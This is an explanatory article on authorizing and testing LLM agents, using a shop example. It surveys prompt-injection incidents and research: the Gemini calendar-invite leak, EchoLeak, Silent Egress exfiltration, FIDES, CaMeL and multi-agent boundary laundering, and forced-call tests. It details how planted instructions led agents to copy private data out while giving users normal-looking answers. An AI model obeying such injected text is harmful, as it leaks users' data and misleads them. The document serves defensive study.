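| Refund to Ben's card | Denied if `destination` has a list | Allowed once Ana approves refunds | Denied if a rule fixes the destination |

### A compromised reviewer

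Companies sometimes have one agent review another's proposed actions before they run. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, tested what happens when the reviewer is compromised. In their pipeline, a supervisor program passes each task to a researcher agent, a validator that approves or rejects it, and an executor that changes a database of email records. They used 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe, and ran the main tests with three random seeds.

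One attack replaced the validator with a routine that approved everything. Without further checks, all the unsafe tasks ran. When the executor also required a signed token for the task and compared the action with a separate policy, none of the unsafe tasks ran, even though the validator still approved them all.

Safin and colleagues then gave the attacker the signing key and tested the token and the policy separately to find out which had worked. The policy alone stopped every unsafe action, while the token alone stopped none because the attacker could sign a valid one. A signature shows that someone with the key approved a request, not that the shop permits it. Tokens may still stop attackers who don't have the key, but the experiment did not test this.

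This comparison used only one seed and reports no confidence intervals. Another seed would be unlikely to change the outcome, since the fake validator made no model calls and the policy check is deterministic. The source of the policy is a more serious limit. In the main tests, the policy copied the labels that the researchers used to score the results, so it was bound to be right. They repeated the tests with a handwritten policy that had no access to the labels, and again no unsafe task ran. But the same team wrote that policy and the tasks, and the policy matched the labels on all 60 tasks. The experiment shows that a correct policy still blocks unsafe tasks when the reviewer fails, but it can't show how often a company's policy will be correct.

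A second attack planted a false approval in a document that the researcher agent retrieved. No unsafe task ran, with or without the policy check, because the validator treated the document as suspicious. But the validator also rejected 49.1 percent of the legitimate tasks. A filter that removed false approval claims before the text reached the validator cut that to 7.4 percent. With the filter on, the validator approved 4.2 percent of the unsafe tasks, but the policy check blocked them. The planted claims were conspicuous, so the filter might do much worse against subtler ones.

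### Human approval

In September 2026, specialists from Amazon Web Services and the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, published advice for companies that run agents. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports that they consider denial by default the most critical design pattern, meaning that when an agent calls a tool, the call is blocked unless a rule allows it. "The model is never the control," they write. They suggest running the rules in Cedar or Open Policy Agent, two existing programs for evaluating access policies.

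They also advise against giving one agent all three of access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. If an agent exceeds a set threshold, software should suspend it without waiting for a person, revoke its credentials and cut off its tools and network access. AWS's *Agentic security* says that some responses still need human judgement. This is expert advice with no published test behind it, and AWS sells products for this monitoring, but the central recommendation matches the experimental results.

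The guidance requires a person to approve any action with serious consequences, however confident the system is. It allows minor actions to run unattended if confidence is high. But if the model supplies the confidence score, injected text can raise it. The shop can avoid this problem by sorting actions by type and amount instead. In separate guidance, AWS recommends human approval for irreversible actions and says that an agent exposed to untrusted content should have only read access.

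A person reviewing a call can notice things that no rule anticipated, such as a refund request that arrives a minute after delivery. But people stop reading the requests if the software asks too often. Zhu and colleagues note that asking before every call interrupts the user and often leads to decision fatigue. In their simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope asked for confirmation 18 to 60 percent of the time, depending on the kind of user. In Progent's AgentDojo tests, 6 percent of policy changes needed approval. The two results measure different things, and neither comes from real people, so they don't show how carefully anyone would read the requests.

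A shop that handles 1,000 refunds a day would need almost 17 hours of staff time to review each one for a minute. If the software approves refunds to the original card and staff see only the exceptions, they have time to check them properly.

Surapani and colleagues say that asking only "Allow this action?" is of little use. The request should show the operation, the exact values, the data involved and the sources that influenced the call, and let the person narrow or edit the call. For the refund to Ben's card, the message might read: "Refund €40 for order 5532 to card 9026. This card did not pay for the order. The assistant read a gift note from another customer before proposing this." The shop's software should write that message from the call itself, since a summary by the model could leave out the card number. The software should then run exactly the call that the person approved, so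 that the model can't change the destination afterwards.

The right person must approve the call. If a gift note prompts a refund during Ana's chat, she can catch it when asked to confirm. But if Ben asks for Ana's money in his own chat, he will confirm the request. A customer's approval protects that customer from injected text but doesn't protect the shop from the customer, so exceptions that could cost the shop or someone else money must go to staff.

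### Arguments that no list can cover

The policy can check a card number against the list, but it can't list every acceptable message. Suppose the shop adds `send_message(order_id, text)`, which sends the courier a message about a delivery. The policy can specify which order and recipient are allowed, but the call would still pass if the model included Ana's home telephone number or a false instruction to redirect the parcel.

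Surapani and colleagues describe the same problem in an email whose body contains a customer's data from a different task. The email's format is correct and its recipient may be permitted, so to catch this, the software would have to know where the text came from and whether the task needs it. For messages to a courier, the shop could replace free text with fixed choices, such as "parcel damaged" or "nobody was home", and let ordinary code write the message. This wouldn't work for an assistant whose job is to write letters.

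### The work of writing policy

Someone has to decide what each tool may do and keep the rules current. If a developer adds an optional `bonus` argument to `refund`, a ScopeGate policy written before the change doesn't restrict that argument. Surapani and colleagues recommend tying each policy to a specific version of the tool and reviewing the policy whenever the tool changes.

General-purpose systems still require this work. *Bounded Agents* (2026) presents an authorization system for groups of agents. Testing it on AgentDojo required a separate configuration for each subject area, with its own classification of actions, forbidden combinations and keywords for interpreting requests.

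The choice of rules also affects how useful the agent remains. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compares two policies on AgentDojo, both combined with the benchmark's built-in defence. The first labels data as trusted or confidential and restricts where it can flow. The second sets rules for individual actions and arguments according to where their values came from. Attacks succeeded 0.6 percent of the time under the first policy and 0.9 percent under the second. Without an attack, the agent completed 33.2 percent of its tasks under the first and 62.5 percent under the second, a difference that a company would miss if it measured only blocked attacks.

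### Permitted calls that add up to harm

ScopeGate's rules apply to one call at a time. Suppose the assistant refunds €40 for Ana's kettle three times, and a programming error gives each call a new idempotency key. Every call has the right order, the right card and an amount within the limit, but the shop loses €80. To prevent this, the decision point must track how much the shop has already refunded for the order. If several agents can issue refunds, they need a shared total, and the software must update it before releasing each payment. Otherwise, two simultaneous calls could both be checked against the old total and pass.

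Different tools can also be harmful in combination. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads a sensitive file and then sends an email. A company may permit both actions, and checking the email alone won't reveal that the agent read the file first. *Bounded Agents* addresses this with rules about combinations, such as forbidding one kind of action after another, but someone has to think of each combination. With 20 tools, there are 400 ordered pairs and 8,000 sequences of three. In the paper's AgentDojo tests, a missing rule of this kind accounted for four of the failures, or 22 percent.

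It is harder to limit how much an agent reads than how much it spends. Surapani and colleagues list limits on accumulated access among the main unsolved problems in agent authorization. An agent working for a customer-service employee can request all the shop's records one after another without breaking any rule. Unlike with spending, no sum of money shows when the total has become harmful. A limit of 50 records an hour would slow a bulk theft, but it would also interrupt the employee on a busy day, and an attacker who learned the limit could stay under it by taking 49 an hour.

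## What can still go wrong when every permission is correct?

Suppose the shop enforces every check described so far. During Ana's session, the assistant can read only Ana's orders, and refunds go only to the card that paid. Ben can still use his gift note to make the assistant copy Ana's address to a place where he can read it. The assistant is allowed to read the address because Ana is, and an ownership check doesn't cover what the assistant does with it afterwards.

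### A calendar invitation that copied private meetings

In January 2026, the security company Miggo published an attack of this kind on Google's Gemini assistant. The attacker sent the victim a calendar invitation with instructions for Gemini in the event's description. Nothing happened until the victim asked Gemini about their schedule, for example "Am I free on Saturday?" (Android Authority, *This Gemini Calendar trick turns a simple invite into a privacy nightmare*, 2026).

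To answer, Gemini read the events in the victim's calendar, including the attacker's, and followed the instructions in that event's description. It summarized the victim's meetings for a certain day and created a new event with the summary in its description. It told the victim only that the time was free. Miggo told The Hacker News that in many company calendars, the attacker could open the new event and read the summary.

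Miggo describes this as a bypass of Calendar's privacy controls. The outcome justifies the description, since the attacker read meetings that the calendar was supposed to hide. But each step was permitted, as the permission graph of Siu and colleagues shows:

```
(victim, private meetings)    ∈ R
(attacker, new event)         ∈ R
(attacker, private meetings)  ∉ R
```

Gemini connected the first two pairs by copying text from one place to the other. Permission checks on reading the meetings and opening the event would both have passed. To detect the leak, the software had to check whether the new event contained the text of the old ones.

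Miggo, quoted in SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini*, says simple filters are inadequate against this attack because a user might well make the same request. Google confirmed the flaw and addressed it, though Android Authority says only that the company added new protections. Miggo's head of research said the attack got past warnings Google had added after an earlier invitation attack by the company SafeBreach. Google could address the cause more directly by making events created by the assistant private by default, or by having Gemini ask the user to approve the event's full text.

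### EchoLeak

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack of that name, in which researchers at Aim Security used Microsoft 365 Copilot to send data outside the victim's company (CVE-2025-32711). An outsider sent an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot about internal matters, it retrieved the email along with the company's own documents, followed the instructions, and put sensitive details into the address of an image in its answer. The employee's software tried to load the image automatically, so the data could leave without the employee clicking anything.

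Microsoft had three protections against this, and all three failed. The injection filter missed the email because it read like an ordinary request to a colleague. The filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers did not recognise a less common way of writing them. The browser loaded images only from approved addresses, but one of those belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any other address on request, and that service delivered the data to the attacker's server.

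Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft scored the severity at 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database at 7.5. Microsoft knew of no case where the flaw was used against customers. Only researchers are known to have carried out the attack, so Reddy and Gujral go too far when they write that the case shows injection "being weaponized".

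They also call the attack a privilege escalation and match one of its steps to broken access control. Copilot read only files that the employee could open, so these labels fit only if authorization also covers who may direct the agent. Microsoft has since begun removing such links and embedded images from content that arrives from outside. It also reportedly lets customers stop Copilot from reading outside messages, which makes Copilot less useful to anyone whose work depends on them.

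### How often data leaves unnoticed

*Silent Egress*, by researchers at eBay, measured such leaks in a test system. The user always asked for a summary of a web page. The agent automatically fetched any page the user mentioned and added its title, description and text to the model's context. That context also held secret data, such as a key for another service, and the model had a tool for making web requests.

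The researchers tested 16 versions of the attack, 30 times each. The versions varied in which of four parts of the page held the instructions, whether the page was delivered directly or through redirects, and whether the model was told to send the secret whole or in four pieces. The agent sent data to the researchers' server in 423 of the 480 runs, or 88 percent, and in none of 120 runs with harmless pages. In 95 percent of the successful attacks, the summary the user received looked normal, so a filter on the agent's answer would have found nothing.

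Splitting the secret made the attack less reliable. Averaged over the combinations, data leaked in 77 percent of runs when the model sent the secret in pieces, compared with 99 percent when it sent it whole. But pieces are harder to catch, because a filter that looks for a complete key won't find one. As a measure of this, the paper reports that split secrets leaked within the first request in 26 percent of runs and within the first three in 16 percent. Neither of these two figures is a sound measure of how well splitting works, because by the paper's own definition the second can't be lower than the first.

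The researchers then tested defences against the simplest version of the attack, again with 30 runs each.

| Defence | Model attempted to send data | Data left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Rule in the system prompt | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Markers around web content | 100% | 100% |
| Rule and markers together | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| List of approved addresses | 100% | 0% |
| Filter for suspicious addresses | 83.3% | 0% |
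| Filter for words such as "password" | 23.3% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking values | 0% | 0% |

The list of approved addresses gives the clearest result, since the model attempted the request every time and ordinary code blocked it every time. The result for the suspicious-address filter is less convincing because the filter blocks any address containing the word "collect". The test attack's address contained that word, but an attacker could choose another. The results for the last two filters are hard to interpret because the model's attempts fell from 100 percent to 23.3 percent and then to zero. These filters inspect a request after the model has written it, so they shouldn't change how often the model tries, and something else probably differed between those runs.

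The 88 percent figure comes from a test of one small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, with the secret in plain view and hardly any standing instructions, so it is not an estimate for current products. Recent frontier models follow injected text much less often. The result for the address list should carry over better, because checking a request against the list has the same outcome whichever model wrote the request.

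### Restricting outgoing connections

The shop's assistant needs few outside connections, so its list of allowed connections can be short. The shop can allow requests to the payment service and the courier, load images only from its own server, and show any other link as plain text so the browser doesn't open it. An assistant that does research on the web can't work with such a list.

Even a short list of approved sites can let data out. EchoLeak used an approved service that fetched other addresses, and *Silent Egress* adds that attackers can use approved sites that they have broken into or that redirect elsewhere. The software should check the final destination after every redirect, and the list should exclude any service that fetches addresses on request.

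The restriction also has to cover every tool that can make a request. Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* describes an attack in which Gemini sent a user's saved details and location to an outside server through its browsing tool. Google's protections against leaks through images did not cover the browsing tool. Google has since blocked this leak.

Where the restriction operates also matters. In the ShadowLeak attack on ChatGPT, OpenAI's servers sent the request. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the theft might therefore never appear in the victim's browser or in the employer's monitoring of its own machines. A company that uses someone else's agent has to rely on the provider to restrict such requests.

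For agents that must browse, Meta suggests limiting requests to addresses from trusted sources, so that the agent can't construct its own. This blocks the usual way of sending out stolen data, which is to put it in the address. An agent that can only choose among 1,024 existing addresses can still reveal at most 10 bits with each choice, less than two letters of ordinary text.

None of these limits would have stopped the Gemini attack, because the data never left Google Calendar. Praetorian, quoted by The Hacker News, makes the general point that data can leak through any field, log, database entry or file that a model can write to. The shop therefore has to check who can read each place the assistant writes to, as well as which servers the assistant can contact.

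### Never all three in one session

Private data, untrusted content and outside communication, the combination that the AWS and SANS specialists advise against, make up what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injected instructions, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

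- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes stored data or other systems, or communicates with the outside.

If a task needs all three, the agent needs human supervision or some other reliable check. The third property is wider than Willison's because it includes changes as well as outside communication. Gemini therefore had all three properties, since creating a calendar event is a change even though it doesn't look like outside communication.

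The shop's assistant also has all three. It reads gift notes and reviews, it reads Ana's orders, and it issues refunds and messages couriers. To run the assistant without supervision under the rule, the shop would have to remove one of them.

| Property given up | What the shop changes | What customers lose |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | The order tool returns only dates, prices and status codes | Answers about gift notes and reviews |
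| Private data | The assistant has no order tool | Answers about their own parcels |
| Changes and outside communication | The assistant has no refund or courier tool, and the chat loads no outside images | Refunds and courier messages arranged in the chat |

Untrusted input is hard to remove. If `get_orders` returns the name of the person who sent a present, Ben can write instructions in the name field. Ana may also paste in a message from somebody else. Removing private data would stop the assistant from telling customers where their parcels are, which is probably what the shop wanted it to do.

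Removing the assistant's ability to act sacrifices the least usefulness here. Ana can press a refund button on the order page, and ordinary code can process the refund. The assistant can still read her orders and her gift notes, because its answers go only to her. There is no such easy choice for an email assistant, because its users want it to read strangers' messages, search the inbox and send replies.

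An agent's properties can also change during a session. In Meta's example, an agent first searches the web without access to private data. The software then permanently switches off the agent's outside communication before the agent opens internal systems. Anything the agent picked up on the web can still influence its work, but it can no longer send private data out.

Meta acknowledges that a person may approve a harmful action without reading it, and that the rule works poorly for background agents because nobody is there to approve their actions. The rule also doesn't cover what Meta calls lower-consequence outcomes, such as misinformation in the agent's answer. Ben's note could still make a read-only assistant tell Ana to pay again on another website, and she could lose money if she did.

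The rule is also crude because it is based on what an agent could do and ignores where data actually goes. It treats a tool that can only send the words "parcel damaged" to a courier the same as one that can email anything to anyone.

### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control is more precise. Software labels each piece of data, carries the labels through every step, and refuses an action if the labels break a rule. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) traces the idea to work by Denning in 1976.

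Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use labels for secrecy and for origin. In their more detailed version, the first label lists who may read the data and the second lists who may have written it. When software combines two pieces of data, it combines their labels:

```
readers(x with y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)
writers(x with y) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)
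```

Suppose Ana wrote her address, and only she and the shop may read it. Ben wrote the gift note, which Ana, Ben and the shop may read. A text made from both may go only to Ana and the shop, and either Ana or Ben could have influenced it.

Costa and colleagues then apply two rules before a tool runs. An action with consequences may proceed only if trusted data alone led to it. Data may go into a channel only if everyone who can read the channel may also read the data. Either rule would have stopped the Gemini attack, because the attacker's invitation led to the new event, and the attacker could read that event, which contained private meetings.

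The two rules protect against different things. If the assistant followed only the rule about readers, Ben's note could not reveal Ana's address to him, but it could still trigger a refund or cancel an order. The rule about trusted data would stop the note from triggering anything, but without the rule about readers, the assistant could still send Ana's address to the wrong person by mistake.

Software can't determine which part of its context a model used, so the cautious solution is to give the model's output the combined label of everything the model has read. Once the model reads one untrusted gift note, every later tool call counts as untrusted, and the assistant can do nothing important for the rest of the session.

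### How FIDES hides untrusted text

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, avoids this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses actions. Suppose Ana asks the assistant to have the courier keep her parcel cold if the sender requested it.

The planning model calls `get_orders`. FIDES passes on the order's status, which is trusted, but stores the gift note and gives the model only a name for it, such as `note_1`. The planning model calls a second model to check whether `note_1` contains a request for cold storage. The second model can read the note but has no tools, and FIDES restricts its output to "true" or "false". The planning model reads the output and, if it is "true", calls the courier tool.

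Ben controls the note, so he may be able to control that answer. He could have the parcel kept cold for no reason, but he can't use a single yes or no to tell the planning model to refund anything. The answer is still untrusted, and the strict rule would block the courier call, so the shop has to decide whether to accept this much influence.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They left out the restricted answers, which most of the benchmark's tasks did not need. The task figures below come from runs without an attack.

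| Agent | Successful attacks | Office tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with rules | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with rules | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES let 21 attacks through when its rules were switched off, because the planning model could open the hidden text and act on it. The rules provide the security, and hiding the text makes the agent more useful while they are on.

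The counts of zero successful attacks exclude three against FIDES that AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded but the researchers rejected after reading the runs. The researchers also marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, so the injected text always had the right label. A company labelling its own data can't do the same, because it doesn't know which fields future attacks will use.

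The rules made the agents much less useful. Across the four areas, the ordinary agent completed an average of 84 percent of tasks without rules and 42 percent with them, and FIDES completed 50 percent. Part of this loss came from the model, GPT-4o, which sometimes confused the names of stored texts or made unnecessary calls. With o1, a stronger reasoning model from 2024, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks, up from 41 percent. Current models, which were not available to Costa and colleagues, would probably do better still.

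Better models can't recover the rest of the usefulness lost to the protection. In about 43 percent of the banking and Slack tasks, the agent has to see the data before it can choose its next step. Some banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rules forbid. A user who wants the agent to follow those instructions has to give up the protection or approve the action personally.

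### CaMeL and its weak point between agents

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates planning from reading even more strictly. One model reads only the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a complete program before any outside text arrives. If Ana asks when her present should be opened, the program might be:

```
order  = get_orders()
answer = reader_model("When should this be opened?", order.gift_note)
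show_to_customer(answer)
```

A second model without tools reads the gift note when the program reaches that line. Ben's note can change the content of `answer` and may affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a branch or a line that issues a refund. CaMeL also tracks where each value came from and checks this against the operator's rules before every tool call. Those rules are necessary because even a program that is right to send a message could send one whose content or recipient came from an attacker.

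*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks while completing a comparable share of the tasks, but that result covers only one agent working alone.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on several CaMeL agents that work together. In the test, a user asked an orchestrator to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. One agent fetched the applicants from a database where the researchers had planted an instruction. The orchestrator treated the result as untrusted, as CaMeL requires, but then put the summary into a written request to a third agent, which handles messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model read the planted instruction as a command, and the agent also emailed the data to an outside address.

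Each agent followed CaMeL's design correctly, but the text lost its untrusted label when it passed between them. The researchers call this boundary laundering. They set no rules about who could receive data, because they wanted to test only whether outside text could change the plan. A rule limiting who could receive the applicants' details might have stopped the email, but only if the label had stayed with the text.

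They also argue that, under a mild assumption about what users can ask for, any such hierarchy of agents can lose control of its plan if one of its tools returns untrusted data. Not every attack succeeds, though. When Peters-Gill and colleagues tried a published attack that had to take over the database agent itself, CaMeL blocked it in all five trials.

Their fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted values to the next agent separately, so that agent's planning model never reads the values. They tested it with five models on MultiAgentDojo, their extension of AgentDojo to groups of agents. Attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL in each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. The small difference between the last two rates suggests that the benchmark's attacks rarely exploit the boundary between agents, but the Slack example shows that an attacker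 who targets it can succeed. Agents completed fewer tasks with multi-CaMeL, though the loss was modest for the most capable models.

### Estimating influence instead of assuming it

Other successors try to mark less text as untrusted. NeuroTaint estimates whether a piece of text influenced a later step. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) reports that in 140 test scenarios where untrusted text was present but had no influence, FIDES raised 94 false alarms and NeuroTaint raised one. In 40 scenarios where the text influenced the agent's choice of steps, FIDES detected the influence in 17 and NeuroTaint in 37.

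NeuroTaint raised a false alarm in all 14 scenarios where harmless sources overlapped in topic, while FIDES raised nine. NeuroTaint's developers ran the comparison, so the results need independent confirmation.

Costa and colleagues acknowledge that FIDES can miss indirect flows of information. It restricts the data that the agent passes along, but someone who sees which tools the agent uses may still learn something from that choice. If the shop's assistant requests cold storage only for medicine, the courier can guess what is in Ana's parcel without reading her order. Preventing this completely would require blocking almost every outside action once the agent has read anything private, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

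### Why the shop still needs its authorization checks

FIDES assumes that the user's messages are trustworthy. If Ben types a request for customer 2041's orders, the planning model acts on trusted text, which satisfies the rule about trusted data. By default, FIDES also treats the reply to the user as harmless and doesn't check it. If `get_orders` has no ownership check, Ben receives Ana's orders without breaking either rule.

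The table compares the three kinds of control on four attacks against the shop.

| Attack | Object-level check | FIDES with both rules | List of approved addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben asks for Ana's orders | Blocks it | Allows it by default | Allows it |
| A gift note makes the assistant send Ana's address to Ben's server | Allows it | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| A gift note makes the assistant save Ana's address in a record that Ben can open | Allows it | Blocks it | Allows it |
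| A gift note makes the assistant give Ana false information | Allows it | Allows it by default | Allows it |

The shop could also have FIDES check replies. Ana's order would then need a label naming her and the shop as its only permitted readers. The software would have to base that label on the order's owner in the database, which the object-level check also uses. Checking replies would also help prevent leaks through an image in the answer, as in EchoLeak.

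The label that records who wrote a piece of text helps against false information even when no rule blocks anything. The chat window can show Ben's words in a separate box marked "Note from the sender", so that they don't look like the assistant's own advice. Ana can then judge a request for a second payment knowing that it came from Ben.

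## How can these flaws be found before an attacker finds them?

A software update can remove any of the shop's protections without anyone noticing. OWASP's *Authorization Testing Automation Cheat Sheet* attributes most authorization problems to features that developers add or change without working out the effect on permissions. It recommends automated permission tests for every release. For an AI assistant, the tests have to cover the whole path from the text the model reads to the action the application takes.

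### Why testing one part misses the chain

Suppose one team at the shop tests the model by typing a hundred requests for other customers' orders. The model declines them all, so the team reports that the orders are safe. But the model never called `get_orders`, so the test didn't show whether that tool checks who owns an order. Another team signs in to the website as Ben, requests Ana's order page and gets an error. The website checks ownership, but the assistant fetches orders by a different route, using the service account. Both teams miss the flaw, and a prompt injection in a product review could still expose 10,000 records.

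Bishop Fox's *Otto Support* describes a practice target that the security company built to teach such chains. An ordinary account should be able to change only its own support tickets, but it can also add notes to other customers' tickets. This is serious because an AI agent reads the notes and may follow instructions in them. Someone testing only the website might call the flaw minor, since it exposes no data. An attacker can also send commands straight to the tool server, bypassing the model, so testers should test that route too. The Cloud Security Alliance likewise advises security teams to evaluate the behaviour of the whole system, not just the model's output.

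### Forcing the unauthorized call

A tester can assume the injection has already succeeded. In a forced-call test, a short program replaces the model and always returns the same unauthorized tool call, and the tester checks whether the application executes it. Mellafe Zuvic used a fixed output this way to compare LangChain's defaults with ScopeGate.

A test with a real model can miss a missing access check if the model never attempts the forbidden call. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reports a test in which three OpenAI models read a forged record and then attempted a forbidden call in 99.4 to 100 percent of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 never attempted it. The paper calls the Claude result uninformative about the check on the tools, because the model's caution prevented the call whether the check was on or off.

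Pydantic's *Unit testing*, a guide for users of its agent framework, shows how to replace the model with a function that returns a tool call chosen by the tester. Because no real model is involved, the test gives the same result on every run. The framework also has a simpler stand-in that calls every tool with made-up values, but those values may not trigger the code that needs testing. In the guide's weather example, the made-up date is in the past, so the test never runs the forecasting code. At the shop, a made-up customer number that belongs to nobody would return no orders even if the ownership check were missing.

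The shop therefore needs test records with known owners. Suppose a test copy of the shop has two dummy customers, Ana (customer 2041), who owns order 5532, and Ben (customer 7316), who owns order 5531. Neither order is a present for the other customer, because the recipient of a present is also allowed to see the order. Before each refund test, the signed-in customer presses the refund button beside their own order. Every forced refund specifies the card used to pay for the order, so the test cases differ only in who is signed in, which tool runs and whose record it affects.

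| Case | Signed in | Forced call | Record | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | `get_orders(2041)` | Own | Allow, and return Ana's order |
| 2 | Ana | `get_orders(7316)` | Ben's | Deny, and return no data |
| 3 | Ana | `refund(5532, Ana's card)` | Own | Allow, and pay once |
| 4 | Ana | `refund(5531, Ben's card)` | Ben's | Deny, and pay nothing |
| 5 | Ben | `get_orders(7316)` | Own | Allow, and return Ben's order |
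| 6 | Ben | `get_orders(2041)` | Ana's | Deny, and return no data |
| 7 | Ben | `refund(5531, Ben's card)` | Own | Allow, and pay once |
| 8 | Ben | `refund(5532, Ana's card)` | Ana's | Deny, and pay nothing |

The test includes four permitted calls because a broken tool could refuse every call and still appear to block the other four correctly. If `get_orders` takes the customer number from the session, as in the safer design, the application may ignore the forced number in cases 2 and 6 and return the signed-in customer's own order. Those cases also pass, because the other customer's data stays hidden.

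The tester should check the tool's result and the dummy payment service's records, not just the chat. The assistant could reply that it can't issue a refund after the application has already paid it.

Running Ben's cases straight after Ana's, and then both at once, can expose faults that a single session would not. The server may have stored Ana's approval, a fault researchers have found in many of the MCP servers they examined, or Ben may receive a database connection that still carries her number.

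The eight cases cover only ownership. The shop also needs forced calls that break its other rules, such as a refund of Ana's order to Ben's card, a refund above the purchase price, and a web request to an address outside the approved list. OWASP suggests keeping the expected answers in a file that both people and test software can read. Its example lists roles and features, and OWASP mentions data as an optional third dimension, which the shop needs because Ana and Ben have the same role.

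A forced-call test can't show how often a real model would make the call. It also covers only the calls the tester thought of.

### End-to-end tests with harmless markers

An end-to-end test runs the real model on injected text in a copy of the shop that holds only dummy records. The tester puts a unique random string, called a marker, in dummy Ana's address, then adds a gift note from dummy Ben with an instruction to send that address to a receiver the tester controls. If the marker arrives, the whole attack chain works.

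The tester should record each stage separately: whether the model received the note, whether it proposed the call, whether the application executed it, and whether the marker reached the receiver. Otherwise, a clean result might only mean that the application never loaded the note. The tester should search for the marker, whole or in pieces, in replies, web requests, courier messages and any record that dummy Ben can open. Mellafe Zuvic generated new markers for his tests and used destinations that no network traffic could reach, so a successful attack couldn't release real data.

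A tester can prove that an attack path exists by succeeding once, but a single failure is weak evidence that there isn't one. If an attack works in 2 percent of attempts, the tester would need about 150 independent attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing it work at least once. Even 100 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of almost 3 percent.

Those figures apply only to the wording tested. Park notes in *Pwning Agentic AI Part I* that a model may refuse one phrasing of a request and comply with another, as Gemma 3 12B did in Mellafe Zuvic's tests. The shop should therefore vary the wording and repeat the tests whenever it changes the model, the system prompt or the tools. It can run the forced-call tests on every release because they take few resources.

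### Scanners that use two accounts

Some of this work can be automated, but an ordinary web scanner signs in with one account, so it can't determine whether a record it receives belongs to another user. OWASP's *Testing for Insecure Direct Object References (OTG-AUTHZ-004)* recommends testing with at least two users who own different objects.

*AuthProbe* (Barach, 2026) presents a scanner that does this for web interfaces. It reads the service's published description, lists the records each test account owns, fetches every record as its owner, and then requests each one using the other account. Some services send an error message with a success code, so the scanner reports a leak only if the request succeeds and the response contains the requested record's identifier. A serious finding stops the release.

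Barach tested AuthProbe on two versions of an invented recruitment service, with three records in each of two accounts. On the version without an ownership check, the scanner found all six possible reads across accounts and reached another record by trying successive record numbers. It reported no flaws in the repaired version. Barach wrote both the scanner and the test services, so the test shows that the method works but not how many flaws it would miss elsewhere. AuthProbe also tests only reading, so it would not detect a missing check on refunds.

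In *403 Forbidden?*, El Hajj Chehade, Hantke and Stock used pairs of accounts to look for access control flaws on live websites. They registered both accounts themselves and swapped identifiers only between the two, which kept real users' data out of the experiment. Across 100 sites, they tested 584 places where access control might matter and got 30 improper responses. Only 19 of these, on seven sites, were exploitable flaws, so someone has to confirm a scanner's findings before calling them vulnerabilities.

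Neither method covers the assistant's own route to the data unless the shop exposes its tools as a web service. The shop still needs the forced calls to test that route.

### MCP-FSD's three-case test

*My Credentials, Please* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes MCP-FSD, a system that automates a forced-call test for MCP servers. It looks for tools that can read files outside their stated purpose, such as a tool for managing one project that can also read the user's passwords. The tests start at the tool call and assume that an attacker has already made the agent call the tool.

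A language model first examines each server's code for file paths that a caller can control. MCP-FSD then works out which files the tool needs and plants dummy credentials outside that area. It runs three cases:

| Case | Request | Sandbox | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the planted credentials | Off | The tool returns them |
| 2 | Do the tool's normal job | On | The job succeeds |
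| 3 | Repeat the request from case 1 | On | The tool doesn't return them |

The sandbox is an operating-system restriction that limits the tool to the files it needs. Case 1 shows that the attack works, case 2 shows that the tool is still usable under the restriction, and case 3 shows that the restriction stops the attack. The shop could adapt this approach by switching off its ownership check on the test copy. If the forced call still doesn't return Ben's order, the test is broken, and passing it with the check on doesn't show that the check works.

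The number of servers shrank considerably along the way.

| Stage | Servers |
|---|---|
| Listed in nine registries | 21,097 |
| Open source and suitable for running locally | 7,222 |
| Started successfully and sorted by function | 4,806 |
| Produced a result from the code scan | 4,292 |
| Flagged by the code scan | 2,818 |

The scan produced 10,304 findings on the flagged servers, and the three-case test confirmed 150 vulnerable instances. The remaining findings can't be treated as false alarms, because one finding can affect several tools and MCP-FSD dropped findings before the test if the tool was unlikely to return a file's contents. For the same reasons, 150 out of 21,097 is not an estimate of how many servers are vulnerable.

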